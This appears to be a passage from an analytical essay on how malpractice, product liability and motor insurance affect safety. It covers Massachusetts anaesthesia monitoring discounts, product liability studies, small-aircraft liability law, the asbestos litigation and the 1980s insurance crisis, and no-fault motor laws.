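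Ward's cases came from the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began in 1984. A claim is closed once the insurer has settled it, fought it to a verdict or seen it dropped. Its file usually contains the medical records, witness statements, experts' opinions and the cost. Serious accidents were too rare for any one hospital to study, but insurers had collected records of them from across the country. Most insurers hesitated to open their files, citing patients' privacy, until one that had lost heavily on anaesthesia, St. Paul Fire and Marine, agreed. By 1999 volunteer anaesthetists had reviewed more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

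In an early group of 156 cases, the reviewers estimated that the two monitors would have prevented 20 per cent of the complications. Those complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million insurers had paid. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989) later examined 1,097 claims and judged that extra monitoring could have prevented 31.5 per cent of the injuries. The oximeter and capnograph together might have prevented 93 per cent of these, and the preventable injuries cost 11 times as much as the others. However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and Caplan (1992) reported in *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* that outcomes strongly bias doctors' judgements of this kind.

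Harvard's hospitals had their own insurer, CRICO. Its director of loss prevention, James Holzer, asked the hospitals' heads of anaesthesia to address the causes of claims, not just their cost, as Jeffrey Cooper recalls in PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*. CRICO opened its claim files to a committee of doctors, including Cooper, a researcher on anaesthetic accidents. The committee wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients, but left out the oximeter because its members expected some senior colleagues to resist it.

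The ASA adopted similar standards in October 1986. An anaesthetist or other qualified person had to stay in the room throughout the operation and continually check the patient's oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature. The ASA only "encouraged" use of the two monitors. According to Eichhorn, in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, the ASA's committee thought it impractical to require such expensive equipment before hospitals could easily obtain it. The ASA made the oximeter compulsory in 1989 and the capnograph later.

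### The agreement of 1987

The JUA's agreement with the Massachusetts Society of Anesthesiologists went further than the national standards. Anaesthetists had to follow the ASA's standards at all times and use both monitors where appropriate. In return, they received a 15 per cent discount on a claims-made policy, which covers claims filed during the year, or 20 per cent on an occurrence policy, which covers injuries that happen during the year, whenever the patient claims. Turpin (1990) reports in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* that the state's insurance commissioner approved the agreement, which was the first of its kind in the country.

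The JUA also lowered the specialty's risk rating in three steps. The table works out what a participating anaesthetist paid for an occurrence policy.

| Policy year starting 1 July | Risk rating | Premium before discount | Discount (20%) | Net premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 4 | $20,210 | $4,042 | $16,168 |
| 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $4,018 | $16,070 |
| 1990 | 3 | $17,219 | $3,444 | $13,775 |

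The premium had been $24,268 at a rating of 5. Between 1988 and 1990, the rating fell by a quarter, but the net premium fell by only 15 per cent because the JUA's base rate for all doctors rose by about 14 per cent.

The reward for using the monitors depends on who received the lower ratings. Turpin says they went to anaesthetists who followed the standards, while Pierce (1987), in *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, says they were planned for the whole specialty. If the whole specialty received them, the monitors saved an anaesthetist about $4,000 in 1988. If anaesthetists who didn't follow the standards remained at a rating of 5, the saving was about $8,100.

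Even the smaller discount, 20 per cent, would pass on a meaningful share of the insurer's saving to the doctor. If the monitors could prevent just over half of all payments, as the early claims review suggested, and premiums only just covered payments, that share would be nearly 40 per cent (t of about 0.4). This rough estimate is far above the near-zero stake of most doctors.

However, the hospital usually had to buy the equipment, and the two devices together cost about $10,000. In *Plans Outlined to Help Departments Get Needed Safety Hardware* (Cass 1987), William Cass, the JUA's risk manager, advised anaesthetists on how to persuade hospital managers to buy the devices. Besides citing the discount, he suggested enlisting the surgeons, who had influence with managers, and pointing out that a hospital without the monitors would struggle to defend itself in court. He added that insurance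 would pay the damages after an accident but would not repair the hospital's reputation.

### The claims that followed

From 1975 until the programme began in July 1987, the JUA received six to eight claims a year for hypoxic injuries (those caused by a lack of oxygen). It received six more in the second half of 1987, all against anaesthetists who had not joined the programme or made full use of the monitors. It then received none from January 1988 to March 1989, and two from April 1989 to February 1990. Investigators traced one to an equipment problem. In the other, which they were still investigating, the anaesthetist had used a capnograph but no oximeter.

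These figures are weak evidence that the discount caused the striking fall in claims. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports 27 major hypoxic claims in the 18 months to the end of 1986, or 18 a year, which is more than double Turpin's average. If those months were unusually bad, claims would probably have fallen even without the discount. Claims also fell oddly fast. Patients often take a year or more to make a claim, so if the JUA counted claims by filing date, some of those filed in 1988 should have been for injuries from before the programme. If it counted them by injury date, more could have arrived after its report.

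Gerald Zeitlin, a Massachusetts anaesthetist who had helped the JUA to promote the monitors, was sceptical too. Zeitlin (1990) pointed out in *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far* that nobody had yet studied deaths between January 1984 and June 1987, so there was no valid comparison of the periods before and after the standards.

### Insurers in other states

Turpin's survey shows how differently insurers elsewhere responded.

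| State | What the insurer asked of anaesthetists | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Use both monitors and document their use | 20% discount |
| Kansas | Follow the ASA standards | 25% discount |
| Texas | Follow the ASA standards | 6% discount in 1987, later 25% |
| Louisiana | Use an oximeter, as a requirement | 20% discount |
| Oregon | Follow guidelines like those in Massachusetts | 15% discount in 1989, lower risk rating in 1990 |
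| Georgia | Attend seminars on preventing claims | 5% discount, up to $1,000 |
| Colorado | Nothing, although it issued safety guidelines | No discount |

New Jersey's insurers waited for evidence before they cut premiums. In California, the Doctors' Company was writing the ASA's standards into its policy for anaesthetists in 1987, according to APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. MMI Companies, another insurer, asked anaesthesia departments to audit themselves and review serious cases, and later added a credit for using both monitors.

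The Texas insurer reported fewer and less severe claims after it introduced its discount. Claims also fell in Colorado, where the insurer credited its guidelines, though it neither required compliance nor paid for it. Without figures for the size of each fall, comparing the two states doesn't show how much more a discount achieves than advice alone.

### How much credit insurers deserve

Anaesthesia was becoming cheaper to insure before the Massachusetts agreement. In 1979 anaesthetists insured by St. Paul filed claims 39 per cent more often than its average doctor, but by 1985 the gap was 4.7 per cent. Wood (1986) reports in *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* that St. Paul lowered anaesthetists' rating from 5 to 4 in July 1985. At the Doctors' Company, an anaesthetist's premium fell from 58 per cent above the average doctor's in 1976 to 17 per cent below it in 1987.

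The monitors were also spreading without discounts. Ellison Pierce, a former ASA president, projected in early 1987, before the agreement took effect, that manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every American operating room by the end of 1988. Doctors also had a legal reason to follow the profession's rules. Eichhorn (2020) argues in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that a doctor who wilfully ignored the standards and injured a patient was certain to lose in court.

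Eichhorn, who helped to write both sets of standards, regards the fall in premiums as a form of proof that they worked, since insurers would not cut prices without a financial reason. Anaesthetists' premiums at Harvard fell by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. But the JUA had tentatively planned all three rating cuts by September 1987, only months into its programme, so the cuts reflected its expectations as well as observed results. Part of the fall at Harvard came from a reduction for every specialty. Average premiums for all Massachusetts doctors also fell by 28 per cent between 1990 and 1995, according to figures in American Medical News (2008).

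Even the number of lives the monitors saved is uncertain. A 2006 analysis of the Closed Claims Project by Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had declined, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Better training and safer drugs could also explain it. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a research review by Islam and Auerbach, describes a randomised trial of oximetry with 20,802 surgical patients. Doctors using oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had no fewer deaths or complications. Even that trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths. Hallinan puts the earlier American death rate from anaesthesia at about one in 5,000 cases, which would mean only about two such deaths among the patients without oximeters.

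The causes of injury give more support to the view that the monitors helped. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that breathing problems accounted for 36 per cent of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s and 14 per cent in the 1990s, and that claims for breathing tubes left unnoticed in the oesophagus almost disappeared. Claims involving patients whose windpipes were difficult to reach with a tube, a problem that neither monitor solves, stayed roughly constant. This pattern is consistent with the monitors working, although claims data cannot prove that they did. The monitors probably prevented one kind of accident while other improvements made anaesthesia safer in general.

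Insurers' most valuable contribution was probably information. Without insurance, doctors would have paid for their own accidents and kept their own records, leaving researchers no central files to study. The discount's separate effect is harder to establish. It may have led slow adopters to start using the monitors sooner, and it gave doctors a financial reason to use equipment that the profession's standards still treated as optional. Holzer, who worked for an insurer, gave most of the credit to anaesthetists' own organisations in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (Holzer 1989).

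### Why anaesthesia suited a discount

Several specialties asked the JUA for lower rates in return for safety programmes, but it accepted only anaesthesia as a suitable test. The precaution in anaesthesia was a machine that everyone in the operating theatre could see, so a doctor could not easily pretend to use it, whereas a surgeon's judgement is much harder to check. The JUA also knew which precaution to reward, because claim files had shown how the worst injuries happened and which device would give warning.

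The JUA and CRICO were the two major malpractice insurers in Massachusetts, so an anaesthetist who disliked the JUA's conditions had few alternatives. The JUA could therefore expect to keep many of the customers whose claims it prevented. An insurer with many rivals might pay for a safety programme and then lose the safer doctors to a competitor.

Most anaesthetists were also willing. Many already did much of what the standards required, and high premiums gave the whole specialty a reason to reduce claims. A minority still needed persuading. Pierce complained in 1987 that some colleagues used no monitoring instruments at all and left unconscious patients alone on ventilators. James Butterick, an anaesthetist in New Hampshire, wrote in *Good and Bad News about Liability Rates and Standards of Practice* that he wanted insurers to impose surcharges and deductibles on such doctors (Butterick).

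Years later, Harvard's heads of anaesthesia asked CRICO to reward doctors for practising emergencies in a simulator. Doctors who take part and complete some shorter activities pay 35 per cent less than those who don't. CRICO can easily check which doctors attended, but it is harder to tell whether they treat patients more safely afterwards.

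## Product liability insurance and the safety of manufactured goods

An insurer can easily find out whether an anaesthetist uses a monitor, but it has a much harder time telling whether a manufacturer has designed a safe lawnmower or aircraft, because engineers make the important decisions years before the first accident.

Product liability is a manufacturer's legal responsibility to customers injured by its products. American courts recognise three main grounds: a flaw in an individual item, a design that makes every item needlessly dangerous, and a failure to warn of a risk. The EU's revised law extends product liability to software.

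As with malpractice, researchers have mostly studied whether liability made goods safer, not whether insurance changed that effect. They track what happened when manufacturers faced more or fewer lawsuits, and rarely distinguish firms that paid claims themselves from firms whose insurers paid.

### What liability adds to market pressure and regulation

Companies may make their products safe even if nobody can sue them, because customers may avoid products they think are dangerous and regulators may require changes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that because of these pressures, liability often adds little to safety, at least for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. For example, demand from buyers led carmakers to start fitting electronic stability control, which reduces skids, before regulations required it. Liability is more useful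 when buyers and regulators overlook a precaution, such as a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. But courts can lack the same information, so they may overlook the shield too.

Their evidence comes mainly from three industries in which lawsuits multiplied.

| Product | Growth in liability | Safety over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
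| Cars | Liability expanded between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

John Graham, who did the statistical work on cars, also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Ford changed the tank after press reports of explosions and pressure from the regulator. It even modified older cars that the new rules did not cover, although a jury might have taken this as an admission of guilt. Graham did not think liability had been necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, but he accepted that it had sometimes been enough to cause an improvement or had made it happen sooner, partly because lawsuits attract publicity.

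These comparisons could easily miss a real benefit. Most follow one country over time, while regulations, technology and driving habits were also changing. Accident totals also include many accidents that no design would have prevented, and a decade may be too short to develop and license a safer version of the vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small and open to criticism, and that markets and regulators may be unusually strong in these three industries. They conclude that liability's effect on safety there was at most small. They weigh this effect against liability's legal expenses, on which the two sides spend more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

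Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this was too little evidence for so broad a conclusion, and that lawsuits also let injured people hold a company to account. Hylton (2013) notes that product liability deals largely with products whose benefits are visible to buyers but whose risks are not. That weakens the argument from market pressure, because customers can't avoid a product over a danger they don't know about. Polinsky and Shavell themselves limit their argument to harm suffered by customers. If a chemical factory explodes and harms neighbours who aren't its customers, its sales may not suffer, so there is more need for liability.

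Interviews and surveys of manufacturers have not settled whether liability makes products safer. For *Designing safer products* (1983), a study for the research organisation RAND, Eads and Reuter interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers. The officials regarded liability as a strong but vague influence on design, because engineers learn from lawsuits that they should be careful but not how careful to be. Two surveys of companies by the Conference Board, a business research group, reached opposite conclusions in 1987 and 1988, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Overview and Perspectives* (1994). Interviews can show how a company makes decisions, but they can't show whether fewer customers are injured as a result.

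### Lawsuits and the development of new products

Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to invent safer products or to stop inventing. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that at low and moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the average cost, liability raised this spending by 15 per cent, but at very high costs the relationship turned negative. Rose-Ackerman (1994) notes in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* that the eleven industries in the high-cost group included the one containing asbestos manufacturers.

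The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing methods, which fits the idea that firms were responding to lawsuits over design. But the study compared firms at one point in time, so the cause could run the other way. Firms that launch many new products may be charged higher premiums because insurers know less about the risks. Higher research spending also doesn't necessarily mean safer products.

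A company can face liability for a defective product it did not make, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, the leading producer of an artificial jaw joint, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer used in the implants and had far more money. Suppliers of such materials earned little from implants compared with their other markets, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

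Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the fall. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability for implants in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

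Vitek's bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem. If Vitek had carried enough insurance to pay its patients, they would have had less reason to pursue DuPont. An insurer might also have examined the jaw implant more closely before agreeing to insure Vitek for that much, though Galasso and Luo did not study Vitek's insurance.

In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against the makers themselves, following 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was under way, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same product category. Other firms selling that type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. The decline did not spread to the defendants' other products, and it ended soon after the lawsuit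 did. Some of the delay had little to do with safety. Lawyers advise firms to be cautious about redesigning a product during a lawsuit because the victims' lawyers may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

The devices that firms did introduce during and after a lawsuit appeared to be safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and firms filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuit lasted. But Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk to a patient. If doctors became reluctant to use these devices on the sickest patients, the devices would look safer than they were.

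*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides better evidence that liability improved safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved some low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, into a category that needs almost no advance review. After the change, their makers could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA requirements. Serious incidents fell. The improvement came mostly from larger firms, while smaller ones, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy, improved less. When the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change detectably. This fits Shavell's account of firms that cannot pay and suggests that liability can protect customers when regulators reduce their oversight.

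### Small aircraft and the law of 1994

The history of small private aircraft in the United States makes it possible to distinguish the care manufacturers took from the care their customers took. By the mid-1980s a maker could be sued over any aircraft it had ever built, including those from the 1930s. Its liability cost per accident death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to $223,600 in 1985. Sontag (1994) reports in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation* that Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 but was still paying $20 million a year and facing about 200 lawsuits in 1993.

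Higher liability may have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to the rising cost of liability. Pilots kept flying old aircraft, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots turned to home-built aircraft, which crash more often. Liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales, but a rise in price can plausibly push customers towards something less safe.

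In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended product liability claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was more than 18 years old. About 70 per cent of the fleet was already that old. These aircraft had already been built, so the law could hardly change how well they were made, but it could change how carefully people flew and maintained them.

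In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this to test whether the right to sue had made owners and pilots less careful. The right to sue works like insurance for the owner, with the manufacturer as insurer. Suppose an accident costs the owner L and the manufacturer pays a share s. The owner bears (1 − s)L, so a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by p is worth only p(1 − s)L to the owner. When the manufacturer's liability ends, s falls to zero and the precaution becomes worth pL.

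Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft and estimated the yearly chance of an accident, allowing for each aircraft's age, model, year of manufacture and use.

| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Aircraft over and under 18, before and after the law | 11 per cent lower |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed | 12 per cent lower |
| Only aircraft aged 17 and 19 | About 15 per cent lower, but not statistically significant |
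| An imaginary law passed in 1987, as a check | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |

In the main estimate, the annual chance of an accident fell from about 0.74 to 0.66 per cent, which would mean about 150 fewer accidents a year. In the version published in 2012, the fall is 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

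Owners and pilots of exempt aircraft were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal, and they stopped using some aircraft. Since the estimates count accidents per aircraft, not per flight hour, part of the improvement must come from flying less. The figures on night flying are rough because they are averages for whole models and cover only two years after the law.

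This is good evidence of moral hazard. Money evidently affects how careful people are even when their own lives are at risk, which is a reason for care that insurance cannot remove. But the study measured a change in customers' care and deliberately held the manufacturers' designs constant, so we cannot tell from it whether liability, or the insurance behind it, had made those designs better or worse. Insurers may also have contributed to the change, because injured passengers who could no longer sue the maker had more reason to sue the pilot, and the pilot's insurer may have become stricter as a result. The accident figures cannot distinguish this effect from pilots taking more care on their own.

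### How insurers price product cover

American manufacturers usually buy product liability cover as part of a general liability policy. The insurer groups similar products into a class and charges a set rate per $1,000 of sales. A firm with $50 million in sales and a rate of $2 pays $100,000. If it makes its product twice as safe and sells the same amount, it still pays $100,000, so its premium pass-through (t) is zero. The premium does discourage sales of more dangerous kinds of product, because a ladder maker pays more per dollar of sales than a cushion maker. But even this pressure is usually weak, since liability adds less than 1 per cent to retail prices on average, according to the National Academy of Engineering's overview.

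Larger firms have enough claims for experience rating. The insurer compares a firm's recent claims with the average for its class and gives the firm's own record a weight, Z, that increases with its size:

Premium = class premium × (1 − Z + Z × actual claims ÷ expected claims)

A hypothetical firm has a class premium of $1 million, expected claims of $650,000 and a Z of 0.4. If safer designs permanently cut its claims by 30 per cent, its premium eventually falls to $880,000. The firm then saves $120,000 a year and the insurer pays $195,000 less in claims, so t is about 0.6. For a rare disaster t is lower, because insurers usually count only part of a very large claim so that one piece of bad luck doesn't dominate the firm's record. Underwriters can also use their judgement to adjust the price, for instance for good quality control, which is a loose form of risk-based pricing.

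The largest manufacturers keep much of the risk themselves. They accept deductibles of millions of dollars, set money aside to pay claims, or insure through a subsidiary known as a captive insurer. They buy outside cover only for losses above what they retain. The stake formula shows how much the stakes of three solvent firms can differ when each faces a $5 million claim within its cover limit.

| Hypothetical manufacturer | Deductible | Pass-through (t) | Stake |
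|---|---|---|---|
| Small, priced by sales and product class | None | 0 | $0 |
| Medium-sized, priced partly by its own claims | $100,000 | 0.2 | $1.08 million |
| Large, keeps the first $5 million of each loss | $5 million | – | $5 million |

The large firm has the same financial reason to prevent this accident as it would without insurance. This affects how to interpret the research on carmakers and leading device companies, which can bear such losses themselves. Insurance is not an obvious explanation if liability did little to make their products safer. If liability did make them safer, the result may not apply to a small, fully insured firm.

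Large firms may still want an insurer for its services. Trout points out that many of them could bear their own losses and buy insurance partly because insurers are better at handling claims. Insurers also employ loss-control engineers, who visit factories, read warning labels and instructions, check testing and quality records, and ask whether the firm could trace and recall a faulty batch. The engineers can recommend changes, and the insurer can refuse to renew the policy if the firm ignores their advice. An engineer who visits many factories may notice a missing warning that the firm overlooked. But the firm's own staff will usually know far more about the design of a new drug or aircraft engine, and it is easier to check that a firm keeps test records than to judge whether it ran the right tests.

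Insurers have sometimes produced safety knowledge for a whole industry. Fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tests electrical goods, and motor insurers later paid for crash tests. But fire insurers had a more direct interest in safe wiring than a toaster maker's liability insurer has, because they paid for a burnt building regardless of who was at fault, while the liability insurer pays only if the maker is legally responsible.

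The research discussed above provides no direct evidence on whether insurance made manufacturers more or less careful. None of the studies compares injuries from the products of insured and uninsured firms, follows a firm's safety record after its deductible changed, or measures the effect of loss-control visits. Viscusi and Moore used firms' spending on insurance as a measure of liability risk. Their result therefore concerns the size of that risk, and it cannot distinguish a firm whose premium followed its own conduct from one that paid the average for its class.

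Trout expects insurers to have less room to reduce harm from products than harm to strangers, because a manufacturer that sells dangerous products already risks losing customers. This argument is weaker when customers cannot see the danger.

### The liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s

Between 1984 and 1986, American organisations' total spending on general liability insurance roughly tripled. Insurers also lowered cover limits, raised deductibles and added exclusions. Some towns closed playgrounds because they could not get cover, and makers of products such as vaccines and sports equipment struggled to find an insurer at any price.

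A working group set up by the federal government blamed the expansion of liability. Many insurers agreed. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing office, they complained that courts increasingly held manufacturers responsible for dangers they could not have known about or prevented. The law professor George Priest added that wider liability had driven the safest firms out of the insurance market. When firms with very different risks pay the same premium, low-risk firms find it too expensive and insure themselves, which raises the average risk and the premium for the firms that remain.

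Consumer groups blamed the insurers. When interest rates were high in the early 1980s, insurers had cut prices to attract premiums they could invest, and when rates fell they had to raise prices again. Some economists instead emphasised insurers' capital. After heavy losses, insurers had less money to back new policies, so cover became scarce. Several states sued insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, in 1988, accusing them of colluding to restrict the terms of cover. Collusion might explain some of the new exclusions, but it less obviously explains the jump in price.

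Falling interest rates cannot fully explain the rise in premiums. An insurer that expects to pay a claim in five years needs 57 cents today for each dollar if it earns 12 per cent a year, and 71 cents if it earns 7 per cent. Yields on American government bonds fell by about that much between 1984 and 1986, which would justify raising premiums by about a quarter. Liability law had been expanding for two decades and did not change abruptly in 1985. Most likely, growing liability made future claims larger and harder to predict, while earlier underpricing and a shortage of capital made premiums rise so suddenly.

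Part of the dispute over liability came from treating very different lawsuits as one, which let each side find accurate statistics to support its position. Hensler, Vaiana and colleagues (1987), in *Trends in Tort Litigation*, concluded that there were at least three types of litigation, each with its own lawyers and costs. Ordinary car accident claims were fairly stable, lawsuits over products and malpractice were growing in size, and mass claims over diseases such as those caused by asbestos followed a third pattern.

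Which explanation is right matters a great deal for safety. If premiums triple because insurers are short of capital, they triple for careful and careless firms alike, so the increase gives neither a reason to change its designs. If premiums rise because of more lawsuits against one type of product, its makers at least learn that the product has become more expensive to sell. The formula for the stake assumes that premiums follow expected losses, but in the mid-1980s premiums plainly did not follow losses closely.

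The crisis could also have been used to test for moral hazard. Within a year or two, many firms lost cover or faced much larger deductibles for reasons that had little to do with their conduct. If insurance had been making them careless, their products should then have become safer than those of similar firms that kept their cover. None of the research above makes that comparison. National accident totals would be a poor substitute because firms also withdrew products and the law kept changing.

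Congress responded in 1986 by making it easier for businesses to insure one another through jointly owned groups, an arrangement it had already allowed for product liability in 1981. Members of such a group pay for each other's accidents, so they have some reason to keep careless firms out.

### Asbestos and claims that arrive decades later

Insurers call harm long-tail when claims keep arriving long after the activity that caused them. Asbestos is the best-known case. Manufacturers sold it for insulation and fireproofing through much of the twentieth century. People who breathed in the fibres could develop lung scarring or cancer, often 20 to 50 years later.

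Clarence Borel started work as an insulator in 1936 and fell ill with asbestosis in 1969. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld his claim that manufacturers had failed to warn him, and many lawsuits followed. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Borel installed the product but was not the customer who chose it, so the makers had little reason to fear that people like him would stop buying.

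Most manufacturers held occurrence policies, so an insurer that sold one in 1950 still had to pay in 1980 for injuries from 1950 and could not raise the premium retroactively. Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, would have made matters worse, because an asbestos maker could go many years with few disease claims. By the time the claims arrived and insurers could raise the price of new policies, workers had already inhaled the dust. Insurers soon excluded asbestos from new policies.

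Delay also weakens the incentive to act early. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1 million payable in 30 years is worth about $231,000 today. A manager who will have retired by then may give it no weight, and the firm may no longer exist. An uninsured asbestos company would have had the same long wait for its lawsuits, but insurance weakened the incentive further, because even a company that survived could pass much of the cost to insurers that had set their prices decades earlier.

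An insurer could still have influenced conduct in time if it had based its premiums on the hazard instead of on claims. It would have had to act on early medical evidence, demand dust controls and warnings, and charge more than rivals that ignored the danger. Rose-Ackerman doubts that lawsuits can deal well with hidden cancer risks and prefers regulation, which does not have to wait for victims to sue.

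After the crisis of the 1980s, insurers used claims-made policies more often. These let an insurer change its price or withdraw as soon as it sees trouble, but the price still depends on claims, and claims for a slow-developing disease arrive just as late as before. If the insurer withdraws before the victims fall ill, the manufacturer must pay them itself, and if the manufacturer has closed, they may receive nothing.

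## Motor insurance, from claims-based pricing to driverless cars

A motor insurer usually learns of an accident within days, whereas an asbestos maker's insurer could wait decades for the first claim. A motor insurer also covers so many drivers that researchers can detect fairly small changes in how people drive. Most motor policies combine liability cover with cover for the policyholder's own car, and several of the studies below measure their combined effect.

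### Compulsory cover and road deaths

Massachusetts made liability cover compulsory for drivers in 1927, and 45 American states had done the same by 1997. These laws mainly affect drivers with too few assets to pay the damages they might owe, so in theory they could make the roads safer or more dangerous, depending on how closely premiums follow the care each driver takes.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the spread of these laws to find out which effect was larger. They followed every state from 1970 to 1998 and allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income and crime. A high death rate may itself persuade people to buy insurance, so they studied only the part of the fall in uninsured driving that resulted from the new laws. This method, called instrumental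 variables, works if the laws affected deaths only by changing who had insurance.

The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 per cent. Road deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage point drop in that share. Cohen and Dehejia interpret this as moral hazard among people who bought insurance because they had to.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. If uninsured drivers cause deaths at the average rate, a group of them that makes up 1 per cent of all drivers causes 1 per cent of deaths. For total deaths to rise by 2 per cent, these drivers would have to become three times as deadly after buying insurance. They may well already be more dangerous than average, which would make the necessary change smaller, but it would still be large. More driving doesn't seem to explain the size of the effect, since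 the estimate grew when Cohen and Dehejia allowed for miles driven.

The method also divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on uninsured driving, and the estimated effect on deaths varied between versions of the analysis. In one version, deaths fell slightly after a law took effect, and in another they rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. In a third, deaths rose significantly, but measures to enforce the law significantly reduced them. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who remained uninsured drove more carefully once they were breaking the law, which offset some of the harm. Even if that is right, the study gives no clear evidence that compulsory insurance increased deaths overall.

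*On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover drivers must buy. This also suggests moral hazard, although states may have raised their minimums for reasons related to road safety.

### No-fault laws

Under a no-fault law, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the accident, and the injured person can sue only if the injury is serious enough or the costs high enough. Sixteen American states had adopted such laws by 1975. Opponents argue that limiting lawsuits reduces the financial penalty for negligent driving and so leads to more accidents. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) examined this argument.

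Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether no-fault motor insurance increases road deaths. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that it had, but when Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data, they found the opposite. Most states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so the early studies could not separate the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They estimated that no-fault increased deaths by about 6 per cent, but the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used only the years around each law. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also linked no-fault laws to higher rates of fatal accidents.

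In a 2015 review on Jotwell, Engstrom nevertheless judged the evidence mixed after nearly a dozen studies. Some researchers found marked increases in deaths in Quebec and New Zealand, where no-fault almost entirely replaced lawsuits. Others used increasingly sophisticated methods on American data and found no effect. The American laws may have changed too little to produce one. According to RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, states with and without no-fault came to resemble each other in how often people sued and how much they received for pain and suffering. The evidence therefore does not establish that no-fault laws made American roads more dangerous.

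No-fault laws change liability as well as insurance. Most drivers were already insured before these laws, so if the laws did make them less careful, drivers must previously have had something to lose from a lawsuit even though their insurer would pay. One likely loss is a higher premium after a claim.

### How a no-claims scale works

Many motor insurers use a form of experience rating in which the premium falls after each year without a claim and rises after an accident that was the driver's fault. French law sets the scale for all insurers, who multiply a driver's basic premium by a coefficient that starts at 1, falls by 5 per cent after each year without an accident, and rises by 25 per cent after each at-fault accident. The coefficient cannot go below 0.5 or above 3.5.

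Suppose a driver has a basic premium of €1,000 and a coefficient of 0.8, and so pays €800. The next premium will be €760 after a year without an accident, or €1,000 after one at-fault accident. If the driver has no more accidents, the €240 difference shrinks by 5 per cent a year and adds up to about €1,090 over five years.

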